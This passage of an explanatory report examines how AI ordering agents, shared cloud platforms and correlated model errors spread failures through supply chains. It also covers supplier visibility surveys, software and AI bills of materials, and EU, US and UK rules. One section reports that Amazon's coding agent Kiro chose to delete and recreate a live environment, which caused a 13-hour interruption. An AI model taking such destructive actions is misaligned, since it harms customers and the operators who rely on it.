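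Older models gave less consistent results. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, found that only 2 of 11 models reproduced the human result that sharing stock information steadies orders. Part of the difference arises because Zhang and colleagues required a result that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Only one of the four models in Jiang and colleagues' main test would have met that standard.

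### Why the results differ

The experiments used different games, and their headline figures measure different things.

| Experiment | Customer demand | Agents' goal | Finding about order swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 4 a week, then 8 | Lowest supply-chain cost | Identical games diverge, most of all upstream |
| Amar | About 12, give or take 3 | Most cash and stock for the agent's own company | Ratios of 7–25 at the retailer and 13–179 at the supplier |
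| Joo and colleagues | Random, from 0 to 8 | Lowest cost for the whole line | Average ratios below 1 in normal weather |
| Jiang and colleagues | Random, from 0 to 8 | Lowest cost for the agent's own firm | Median variance about 2–3.5 times that of demand |

Differences in customer demand alone can explain much of the gap between Amar's ratios and the others. Suppose an agent alternates between ordering twice the average demand and ordering nothing. In Amar's game, its orders would alternate between 24 and 0, a variance of 144. Demand there had a variance of about 9 at most, so the ratio would be at least 16. In the typhoon game, the same ordering pattern would alternate between 8 and 0, a variance of 16. Random demand from 0 to 8 has a variance of 6.7, so the ratio would be only 2.4.

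The typhoon experiment and the one by Jiang and colleagues used the same customer demand but gave different results. Joo and colleagues used newer models and told them to minimise the cost of the whole line. Either change could have steadied the orders, and nobody has tested them separately. Prompt wording can also greatly affect costs. In the student comparison, a more specific description of the goal cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised GPT-5 mini's from 2,142 to 2,620.

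All these games leave out much of what real companies face. They have one product, and each firm has only one supplier. A real buyer that runs short can try another supplier or call to ask why, which may reduce the swings in orders. Real suppliers also set minimum order sizes and offer bulk discounts, which encourage buyers to order in batches. In most tests one model ran all four firms, whereas real companies adopt agents at different times. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) comes closer to early adoption by having a model run only the retailer while fixed formulas run the other firms.

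### Ordering systems in real companies

The best field evidence comes from two Chinese retailers, whose systems are specialised programs without a language model, not AI agents in the sense used here. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of October 2025, Alibaba's program handled restocking for every product the company sells on its Tmall site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The program sets a target stock, subtracts the goods in the warehouse and on the way, and orders the difference. The formula therefore always accounts for the supply line, which Sonnet's agents mostly failed to do.

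JD.com tested another such program on 331 snack and cake products in September 2025. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, report that holding stock cost about 30% less than under the company's existing system, and products were in stock slightly more often. Both retailers judged success by their own stock levels and shortages, so a program could do well and still send suppliers orders that swing widely.

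*Flowr* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that uses a language model and was designed for a supermarket chain. The agent drafts orders for a supervisor to approve, and during evaluation it marked two products for human review because the demand forecast was uncertain. The supervisor could stop an absurd order, but the evaluation covered the quality of the draft orders, not their effect on suppliers.

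Suppliers could start to fill this gap with records they already have. For example, the motor maker could compare how much the pump manufacturer's orders varied before and after the manufacturer began using an agent. The motor maker would also need the manufacturer's sales figures, because a change in demand for pumps could have the same effect on its orders.

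## Shared platforms and failures that hit many firms at once

A wrong date or an inflated order passes from one company to the next, so each company has a chance to stop it. Other failures reach many companies at once because those companies all use the same cloud platform, AI model or security program. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. It is a particular problem for backups, because a backup supplier helps only if it still works when the first one fails.

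### Why a second supplier may not be a backup

Suppose the pump manufacturer can buy motors from two makers, and each is unable to take orders 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.01% of the time. Now suppose both makers also take orders through the same cloud platform, which fails 0.5% of the time. If c is the chance that the platform is down and p is the chance that a maker is down for reasons of its own, the chance that n makers are all unavailable is:

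c + (1 − c)p^n

| Motor makers | Nothing shared | Shared platform that fails 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% (88 hours a year) | 1.5% (131 hours) |
| 2 | 0.01% (53 minutes) | 0.51% (45 hours) |
| 3 | 0.0001% (32 seconds) | 0.50% (44 hours) |

With a shared platform, adding a third maker saves less than an hour a year. The figure for two makers would still be about 0.5% if the original 1% already included the platform's failures.

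A buyer may not know that its suppliers share anything. The two makers could use different agent vendors and different models, but both models could run on the same cloud, or both vendors could send their requests through the same gateway software, such as LiteLLM. Failures can also spread between suppliers that share nothing, which the formula does not account for. If one model provider fails and its customers all switch to another, the extra traffic may overload the second provider.

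### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack techniques.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of file that had 21 fields, when Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. For months this did no harm, because every file had a wildcard in the last field, which matches anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, a new file required a real comparison in that field, so Falcon tried to read the missing value and Windows crashed.

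CrowdStrike had several checks, but they all missed the same fault. Its automated tests used a wildcard in the last field, and so did the first files it sent to customers. A separate validation program assumed Falcon would supply all 21 values. The success of the earlier releases was therefore weak evidence that the next one would be safe, although CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists that success among the reasons for sending it.

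CrowdStrike sent out the faulty file without first trying it on a small group of computers, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Customers could choose to run an older version of Falcon, but that setting did not cover files of this kind. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those already stuck in a loop of restarts. By 29 July, ten days after the release, about 99% of the usual number of computers were online. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing such files in stages and letting customers decide when and where to install them.

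A company with a spare server could have lost both machines if they ran Falcon on Windows and were online during those 78 minutes.

### Conflicting automation at AWS

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. In October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region lasted about 14 and a half hours. Users lost access to many services, including ChatGPT, Disney+, Snapchat and the payment app Venmo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025).

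AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. AWS had one program, the Planner, that drew up lists of addresses to publish. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, published them. Each copy ran in a separate group of data centres so that the others could carry on if one failed. The fault developed in four steps:

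1. One Enactor began to publish a list but ran unusually slowly.
2. The Planner produced many newer lists, and another Enactor quickly published one of them.
3. The slow Enactor overwrote the newer list with its old one. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by now that check was out of date.
4. The faster Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old list, which removed every address for the database.

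This left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. AWS ran several Enactors to make the system more reliable, but the fault could not have happened with only one.

The engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but other services had trouble for almost 12 more hours. The system that manages rented servers had lost its registrations for many machines, and it had so many to renew that attempts expired before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, automatic health checks removed working network equipment because the connections to new servers were not ready. The outage was a cascading failure inside AWS, although its customers experienced it as a common-mode failure.

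Servers that were already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But some backups depended on Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some users of AWS's data-analysis service could not run queries in any region, because the service relied on a login function there. Callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre service heard busy tones or error messages, so a supplier whose online ordering had failed might also have been unreachable by phone.

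### AI tools in Amazon's outages

The programs that conflicted in October 2025 followed fixed rules, but an AWS interruption two months later involved an AI agent. According to *The Standard*'s summary of a *Financial Times* report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system used by customers. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

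Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

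The two accounts of the December event are mostly compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action but can carry it out only if someone has given it the necessary access. Amazon's response included requiring peer review for access to live systems, which suggests that the earlier checks were too weak. The damage was small partly because of which service the agent was working on. The same mistake in a database that other services depend on could have affected far more companies.

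Amazon's shop had more serious trouble in March 2026, with four major incidents in one week. In one, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). An internal document initially listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the phrase before a meeting about them, according to the *Financial Times*. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, it said, an engineer followed wrong advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It is unclear whether this was the six-hour outage.

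Even on Amazon's account, the case resembles the laboratory experiments in which agents accepted an outdated notice as fact. The agent could affect the live system only through a person, but that person trusted it. Any company that sold through Amazon would have lost orders during the six hours, however reliable its own systems were.

### Cloud and model outages in 2026

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems rather than cyberattacks. The table lists four of these incidents, along with the model-provider outages described in *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026).

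| When | What failed | Stated cause | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | A Cloudflare service for customers with their own internet addresses | A clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every address range | Connections timed out during a six-hour outage |
| March | AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Drone strikes | Customers had to move their work to other data centres |
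| 3 September | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | A routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure issue at Anthropic and an outage at SpaceXAI's Memphis computing centre | Some users lost access to chatbots, APIs and coding agents |
| October | Google Cloud in London | An underground cable fault, then a fault in the power-switching logic | About six hours of trouble for Royal Mail, banks, courts and hospitals |
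| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden Windows defect | Email, Teams and the Copilot assistant failed in an outage of more than 24 hours |

The Microsoft failure required three ordinary conditions at once, which Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists as reduced capacity during planned maintenance, extra traffic from Teams and the daily peak in North America. The servers should have handled this load, but the defect made them unresponsive. The service then automatically redistributed traffic, which presumably put more strain on the servers that still worked. The failure could have affected an ordering agent even if its model and cloud platform were working, because quotations and order confirmations often arrive by email.

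The September outages matter most for companies that keep a second model provider as a backup, because a gateway that switched from one affected provider to another could have received errors from both. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. OpenAI's first problem lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 a.m. Pacific time, and Anthropic's ended by 9:16. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

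Nobody has confirmed a common cause. SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by the Memphis outage, and Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez had reported in *Fortune* in May that Anthropic was renting Elon Musk's data centre. This may link the Claude and Grok failures, but Anthropic has not confirmed the link, and it would not explain OpenAI's routing error.

If the three providers failed for unrelated reasons, and each was down 1% of the time in two-hour outages, all three would be down together about once in 76 years. At 2%, it would happen about once in ten years. These rates are invented, and partial outages like those in September are probably more frequent than complete ones. The calculation is a reason to look for a link, but it is weak evidence that one exists.

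### From failed computers to missing goods

Losing a cloud platform for a few hours may only delay an order, but a failure that lasts for weeks can stop goods from moving, as happened after the NotPetya attack of June 2017. Russian military intelligence planted the malware in accounting software that Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. The malware spread through multinational companies' Ukrainian subsidiaries to their offices around the world.

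*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) describes the physical effects. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its staff ran the business manually for ten days, and volume fell by only 20%. At its terminals in the port of New York and New Jersey, the gate system failed and workers used paper documents. The drug company Merck could not fill orders for some vaccines. Customers of FedEx's European delivery business still had delays six weeks later. A company that had replaced most of its buyers and dispatchers with agents would probably find it harder to switch to manual work as Maersk did.

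To measure how the damage reached other companies, the researchers then identified eight large listed companies that the malware had hit directly and used a database of business relationships to find 233 of their customers. They compared the change in these customers' profits with the change at similar-sized companies in the same industry and country that did not buy from the eight. Their full sample covered 15,781 companies from 2014 to 2018.

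After the attack, the customers' annual operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of the typical company's profit. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies lost. The published version (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) kept the fourfold estimate.

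The $7.3 billion figure is highly uncertain. The standard error of the 1.3-point estimate is 0.6 points, which gives a 95% range of about 0.1 to 2.5 points. If the total loss scales with that estimate, it could be from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. The evidence that customers lost money is good, but the evidence that they lost exactly four times as much as the companies the malware hit is much weaker.

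The loss was concentrated among customers with few alternatives. Profits fell by 2.9 points at those with one to four suppliers in the affected supplier's industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. This supports the usual advice to have several suppliers, but in most cases the alternative suppliers were still working. A customer of Maersk could turn to a shipping company that NotPetya had not hit. If every shipping company used the same cloud platform and it went down, a customer with five shipping suppliers might be no better off than a customer with one.

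Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' own suppliers or on the affected customers' own customers. The affected customers drew on cash and bank credit, which let them maintain investment and employment. The attack also came during an economic expansion, when credit was easy to get, so a similar attack during a recession might spread further.

Simulations suggest that some failures could travel much further. Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used Hungarian tax records to map which companies bought from which, then simulated the failure of each one. Losing any one of the most critical 0.035% or so of companies would affect about 23% of national production. Their position in the network mattered a great deal, and their size did not explain the effect. The simulation passes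 shocks from tier to tier, whereas NotPetya's measured losses stopped after one tier. Real companies have stock, credit and time to find substitutes, and the NotPetya study may also have missed small losses further away. The Hungarian figure is best read as an estimate of what could happen if companies could do little to adapt.

### When buyer, seller and checker make the same mistake

Companies that use the same model can also share a weakness in it, even when the model is working normally. Suppose a production schedule gives a delivery date as 03/04, meaning 3 April. The motor maker's sales agent, the pump manufacturer's ordering agent and a separate checking agent might all read it as 4 March. Their readings would match, so nobody would ask about the date.

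Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions were systematically correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

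Models agreed more when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, which is a problem for a company that buys the two best models from different developers to get independent opinions. More accurate models still make fewer mistakes, so they may share fewer errors in total even if a larger proportion of their errors match.

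The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a checker will miss an error. Suppose, as an invented example, that the ordering agent and the checker each misread 5% of quotations, and that each misreading has three equally likely forms. If their errors are independent, both will misread 0.25% of quotations and agree on the same wrong reading for about 0.08%. But some quotations are confusing for any model. Suppose instead that the checker misreads 40% of the quotations that the agent misreads, and that 60% of these shared misreadings match. They will then agree on a wrong reading for 1.2% of quotations, about 14 times as many.

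Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, even though one may be closer to the truth than the others and attract better models for that reason. Multiple-choice tests also differ from reading quotations, and newer models have replaced those in the study. A company could measure the overlap on its own documents by giving both models old quotations whose correct prices and dates it knows.

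Similar models could also cause many buyers to act the same way at the same time. In the typhoon experiment, agents ordered extra stock after a warning, and how much they ordered depended on the model. If hundreds of importers used the same model, their extra orders might reach the same factories on the same day. Each order would look reasonable by itself, but together they could create the shortage the agents were trying to avoid.

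### Large platforms and many small ones

Small systems fail too, often with fewer people to repair them, so these cases do not necessarily mean that companies should avoid large platforms. AWS's engineers identified the source of the October failure within 50 minutes, in the middle of the night. The pump manufacturer probably could not diagnose a failure that quickly on a server in its own office.

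Large platforms can also fix security flaws quickly for all their customers. Before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had released a patch for one of the weaknesses the malware used, but many companies reportedly put off updates for fear of disrupting their software. A cloud provider can install such a patch on its own systems without waiting for each customer. However, updating many computers at once can also spread errors, as happened when CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to millions of computers.

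Black Hat MEA's *Is your most dangerous vendor the most connected one?* argues that companies should worry less about their weakest supplier and more about the one that everybody relies on. Black Hat MEA organises security events and the article draws on reports by security vendors, but the cases above support its argument. CrowdStrike and AWS did so much damage because so many companies used them, and neither was known as a weak supplier.

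A shared platform can reduce each supplier's downtime but make suppliers more likely to fail together, so the safer arrangement depends on what the buyer needs. Suppose suppliers' own servers are down 2% of the time, while a shared platform is down 0.5% of the time. A buyer that needs one particular supplier is better off if that supplier uses the platform, because it will be unavailable a quarter as often. A buyer that can use either of two suppliers is better off if they run separate servers, provided their failures are independent, because both will be down at once only 0.04% of the time, compared with 0.5% on the platform.

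A company can get some of both benefits by keeping its systems partly separate. NotPetya cost the advertising group WPP about $15 million, compared with $300 million for Maersk, and Crosignani and colleagues note that WPP's systems were not fully integrated. Separation does not explain the whole difference, because WPP does not run a shipping business.

The length of a failure matters as much as its frequency. If the pump manufacturer has two weeks' supply of motors, it can probably keep producing through every cloud outage in the table. It would have more trouble if malware disabled both motor makers for a month, even if that happened only once in ten years.

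## What a buyer can see beyond its direct suppliers

A buyer that wants a real backup has to know what its suppliers have in common. The pump manufacturer can ask both motor makers which cloud platform, AI model and gateway they use. They may refuse to answer, and they may not know what their own suppliers use.

### Why the view usually stops at tier 1

The manufacturer can question its agent vendor because it pays the vendor and could switch to another. It has no contract with the model provider, the gateway or the cloud platform, so they don't have to answer its questions. The vendor could pass the questions on, but it may have signed confidentiality terms, and a small vendor has little influence over a large cloud company.

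Suppliers also have commercial reasons not to name their own suppliers. If the motor maker named its bearing maker, the manufacturer could estimate the motor maker's costs and bargain harder. McKinsey's *Supply chain risk pulse 2025* (2025), a survey of 100 companies, found that 58% had mapped their tier 2 suppliers, but fewer than half of those companies were in regular direct contact with these suppliers. Respondents said they had limited resources and that tier 1 suppliers were reluctant to introduce them.

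Sometimes the tier 1 supplier has no information to pass on. EcoVadis' *80% of Tier 1 Suppliers Have No Process for Managing Sustainability Risks* reports that most direct suppliers do not manage sustainability risks in their own supply chains. EcoVadis rates companies on sustainability, not security, but a supplier that has never asked about working conditions at a steel mill has probably not asked about the mill's software either.

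Companies often assess a vendor with a questionnaire before signing a contract, and perhaps again each year. The answers describe the vendor at one moment, and often nobody checks them. EcoVadis reports that 42% of the companies it rates rely on unverified supplier questionnaires and only 20% conduct on-site audits.

A questionnaire also misses changes a vendor makes after answering it. The vendor can switch to another model, or it can add agents to software that customers already rent, as Procurify did in July. Neither change requires a new purchase that would prompt a review.

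Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer must tell the customer before another company starts handling that data. Many vendors therefore publish lists of these subcontractors. A list may show which model provider the vendor uses, but it need not include the model's version or suppliers that never handle personal data.

### How many companies look further

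The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. The table shows how many had formally reviewed the potential cyber risks from their immediate suppliers, and how many had done so for their wider supply chain.

| Business size | Businesses surveyed | Reviewed immediate suppliers | Reviewed wider supply chain |
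|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 1,154 | 12% | 5% |
| Small | 507 | 22% | 10% |
| Medium | 296 | 30% | 13% |
| Large | 155 | 48% | 24% |
| All | 2,112 | 15% | 6% |

The overall figures mostly describe micro businesses, which make up the great majority of UK companies. The figures for large businesses come from a small sample, so the 48% could easily be off by eight points. The question covers only formal reviews, but a formal review may be just a questionnaire.

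If every company checked its direct suppliers, those checks could in principle cover a whole chain. The pump manufacturer would review the agent vendor, the vendor would review the model provider, and the provider would review the cloud platform. If each review had a 30% chance of happening, independently of the others, all three would happen 2.7% of the time. At the large-business rate of 48%, all three would happen 11% of the time. Technology companies probably review their suppliers more often than average, but each would also have to pass on what it learned.

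Buyers can ask for a certificate instead of doing their own review. Only 11% of businesses require suppliers to hold any security certificate or accreditation, though the share among large businesses rose from 21% to 41% in a year. The UK's Cyber Essentials certificate covers basics such as firewalls and software updates, so the manufacturer would learn little from it about the model inside an agent. Buyers also accept weaknesses they have found. One medium-sized firm in wholesale or retail told the interviewers that it had raised the lack of multi-factor login in its new customer-records software with the supplier, then bought the software anyway.

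For goods, Achilles (2026), which sells supplier-risk services, asked 2,805 organisations how much visibility they had into the tier 2 and tier 3 suppliers involved in their operations. Only 6.2% answered "full", while 25% chose "good", 22.3% "partial", 27.9% "limited" and 18.6% none. Respondents rated themselves, so companies with similar visibility may have chosen different answers.

The same survey suggests that about 33% of respondents, or 40% of those that carry out audits, occasionally or frequently find discrepancies between audit results and what suppliers report. The heading on Achilles' chart supports this reading, but its commentary uses the same percentages to describe how often companies conduct audits, so the finding needs some caution.

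Other surveys show a similar drop after tier 1. McKinsey found that 95% of companies could see risks at tier 1 and 42% at tier 2 or beyond. EcoVadis' *Procurement Leaders Now See More ROI from Supply Chain Innovation Than Compliance* (2026) used a stricter measure in a survey of 1,000 multinationals. Nearly 80% could see the sustainability performance of more than half their tier 1 suppliers, but only 12% could at tier 2.

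Managers' confidence is a less reliable guide than these figures. Sphera's *supply chain risk survey report 2026* (2026) surveyed 800 procurement and supply-chain chiefs. It found that 98% were confident that their supplier-risk data were complete and current, and all were confident that they would detect a supplier's financial distress before it escalated. Sphera, which sells risk software, noted that their more detailed answers did not fully support this confidence.

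### What a bill of materials lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It gives a buyer some information about deeper tiers without a contract at each one. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has defined seven minimum fields, which Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, explain. An SBOM for the software beneath the ordering agent might include this entry for an invented package:

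| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier name | Example HTTP Project |
| Component name | examplehttp |
| Version | 2.4.1 |
| Other unique identifier | pkg:pypi/examplehttp@2.4.1 |
| Dependency relationship | The AI gateway depends on this package |
| Author of the SBOM | The agent vendor's build pipeline |
| Timestamp | 1 December 2026, 09:00 UTC |

If someone discovered malware in version 2.4.1, the vendor could search its SBOMs instead of inspecting every server. In March, a company with accurate, current SBOMs could have checked quickly for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. But an SBOM for LiteLLM would probably not have revealed the danger beforehand, because it would not have listed Trivy.

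An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) also lists components that are not ordinary packages. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes it as a record of items such as models, datasets, configuration files and evaluation results. For an agent, it would also need to cover prompts and tools. Chu has released a reference format called ABOM and a program that checks whether a file follows it.

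The table compares what the two lists could include for the ordering agent.

| Part of the agent | SBOM | AI-BOM | What neither list establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package in the gateway | Name and version | Name and version | Whether someone has stolen the maintainer's password |
| Rented model | Only the software that connects to it | Provider, model name and version | Whether the provider has changed how it runs the model |
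| The vendor's quotation reader | The software that loads it | Base model, training data and licence | Whether training planted a hidden behaviour |
| Standing instructions | Usually nothing | Version of the text | How a new model will interpret them |
| Stock-database connection | The software on the vendor's side | The MCP server's name and address | What the server will do after its author changes it |
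| Freight calculator that the agent installed today | Nothing | Nothing, unless the vendor updates the list | Whether the calculator is safe |
| Supplier's quotation | Nothing | Nothing | Whether its contents are true |

The last two rows cover run-time dependencies, which the vendor cannot list beforehand. The vendor could record each tool and document as the agent uses it. That record would help after an incident, but it would not show the buyer what the agent will use later.

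Data can also change without a new version number. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an outside source can change in content or format without warning, and that a company can update the documents an agent searches without changing the model. Two agents with identical AI-BOMs could therefore place different orders. An AI-BOM also cannot close the gaps in verifiability and observability that they identify in AI systems in the same paper, because knowing which model an agent uses is not enough to predict its behaviour.

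### How complete real ones are

SBOMs often omit information they are designed to hold. Bhuiyan and colleagues used GitHub's tool to generate SBOMs for 10,000 of the most popular GitHub projects across ten programming languages. None fully met the NTIA minimum, because they lacked supplier information. The tool also listed transitive dependencies only when the packages that needed them had a version number. SBOMs for less popular, less carefully maintained software may be worse.

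Different tools also produce different lists for the same program. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested two popular ones, Syft and the security scanner Trivy, which attackers compromised in March. Syft found 43.78% of the dependencies in JavaScript projects and Trivy found 32.71%. In Rust projects, Syft found 100% and Trivy found 83.85%. If a project had no lockfile, which records the exact version of every installed package, both tools produced an empty SBOM. A buyer could wrongly conclude from this that the program has no dependencies.

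*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it evaluated was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences, often because the projects had missing or inconsistent records. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, cites work showing that an attacker could also manipulate the list with a project file written to confuse the tools.

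AI-BOMs are even less complete. Erfan and colleagues generated them for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each and scored how many of the expected fields were filled in. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, which overstates how useful the AI-BOMs are. The average AI-BOM earned about 57 points before deductions, and 28 of those came from fields that nearly every AI-BOM had, such as its own serial number.

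The more informative fields were often empty:

| Field | Lists with an entry | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 38,542 | 39% |
| Training settings | 24,884 | 25% |
| A description with real content | 211 | 0.2% |
| Degree of autonomy | 0 | 0% |

The tool that generated the lists collects only what it can find on a model's public page, so some of these gaps may come from the tool. The score also counts a field as filled whether or not its entry is true. The study does not cover closed models that companies can only rent, like the one behind the ordering agent. Makers of closed models usually disclose less about their training data.

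### The rules in December 2026

Reid and colleagues argue that individual organisations and voluntary coalitions cannot close some of the gaps between companies. Several laws now require companies to check suppliers or disclose information, but few apply far down the chain.

| Rule | Who has duties | Dates | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products sold in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Reports cover exploited flaws in any component; SBOMs must cover at least tier 1 |
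| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | Tier 1 |
| EU financial regulation DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Since 17 January 2025 | Tier 1, and deeper tiers for critical or important functions |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | One link, from the model provider to companies that build on the model |
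| US federal software policy | Federal agencies, and their suppliers through contracts | Current policy since January 2026 | Tier 1, and deeper if an agency asks for an SBOM |
| UK NIS Regulations | Operators of essential services and some digital services | Since May 2018 | Mainly the regulated organisation's own systems |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Also data centres, managed IT providers and designated critical suppliers | Introduced in November 2025 | Tier 1 suppliers that a regulator designates |

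**Cyber Resilience Act.** Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a severe security incident or that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, but manufacturers must also inform affected users. From December 2027, manufacturers must also draw up an SBOM covering at least the product's top-level dependencies, though they won't have to publish it. For the 48-project stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, the SBOM could stop at the 4,664 direct dependencies and omit the rest of the 11,508 packages.

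The act covers products, so an ordering agent that customers use only over the internet may fall outside it. It also places no duties on volunteers who publish packages with no commercial purpose. But if the pump manufacturer sells network-connected pumps in the EU, it must itself comply as a manufacturer.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations to manage cyber risks, including those from their direct suppliers and service providers. It covers makers of machinery and electrical equipment, so medium-sized EU makers of pumps, motors and bearings would probably have to comply. The directive relies on each company to check its own direct suppliers. Many member states missed the deadline for writing it into national law.

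**DORA** requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for technology services. When a service supports a critical or important function, the register must also list the subcontractors that effectively underpin it and their position in the chain. Of these rules, DORA comes closest to producing a map of several tiers, but firms submit their registers to regulators, not to one another.

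DORA also lets EU authorities directly oversee technology providers that they consider critical to the financial system. Their first list, published in November 2025, had 19 providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The pump manufacturer could benefit if this oversight made a shared cloud platform safer, but the manufacturer would have no right to see the findings.

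The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the model's capabilities, limits, technical requirements and training data. Providers must also publish a summary of the training content, which can describe the main sources but would not reveal 250 poisoned documents. Most open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty but not from the public summary. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026.

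The agent vendor should therefore receive some information about its model. The act generally doesn't require the vendor to pass that information to the pump manufacturer, because the act doesn't class ordering motors as a high-risk use.

In the United States, an executive order of May 2021 made software bills of materials (SBOMs) part of federal software purchasing, and the government later required suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the government-wide attestation rule, which it considered burdensome and unproven. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still ask for an attestation or an SBOM. These rules give private buyers no rights, though a vendor that already produces SBOMs for the government could easily share them with other customers.

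Several large US AI companies have also voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors.

**United Kingdom.** The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend the 2018 regulations to companies that manage other firms' IT, and would let regulators designate suppliers whose failure could disrupt essential services. Regulated organisations would have to give notice of serious incidents within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72. The rules would not cover an ordinary maker of industrial pumps unless a regulator designated it. The government has a voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, which 22% of businesses in the breaches survey recognised. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act's duties on model providers.

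### Cost, paperwork and a map for attackers

One objection to more disclosure is the work of reviewing it. Security teams often compare an SBOM with a database of known flaws, but this can produce false alarms because a program may include a flawed package without using the flawed part. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that 92.0% of the warnings from such comparisons in its case study were false alarms. A team that spent an hour on each warning would spend 11.5 hours on false alarms for every real problem it found. The paper also found that tracing which functions a program calls removed many of the false alarms. Tracing requires access to the code, so the vendor can do it more easily than the pump manufacturer.

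Small suppliers may also have to answer similar questionnaires from many customers, and sharing the answers could reduce this work. EME Outlook's *Supply Chain Cyber Risk Reaches Critical Point*, which covers research by the supplier-assurance company Risk Ledger, reports that 93% of organisations supported an industry-wide system for sharing them, and that 24% could not identify risks concentrated in shared suppliers and subcontractors by their own account. A common system might reveal that both motor makers depend on the same platform, which neither would know from its own records, but it would also become a valuable target for thieves.

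Critics also argue that companies produce documents to satisfy a rule and then ignore them. There is some evidence for this. In a survey of 500 IT decision-makers reported in ISE Magazine's *One in Four Businesses Hit by Supply Chain Cyber Incidents*, 48% of organisations had kept working with suppliers despite known security or resilience concerns. Some may have had no alternative or reduced the risk in other ways. But a company that knows about a weakness can at least limit the supplier's access.

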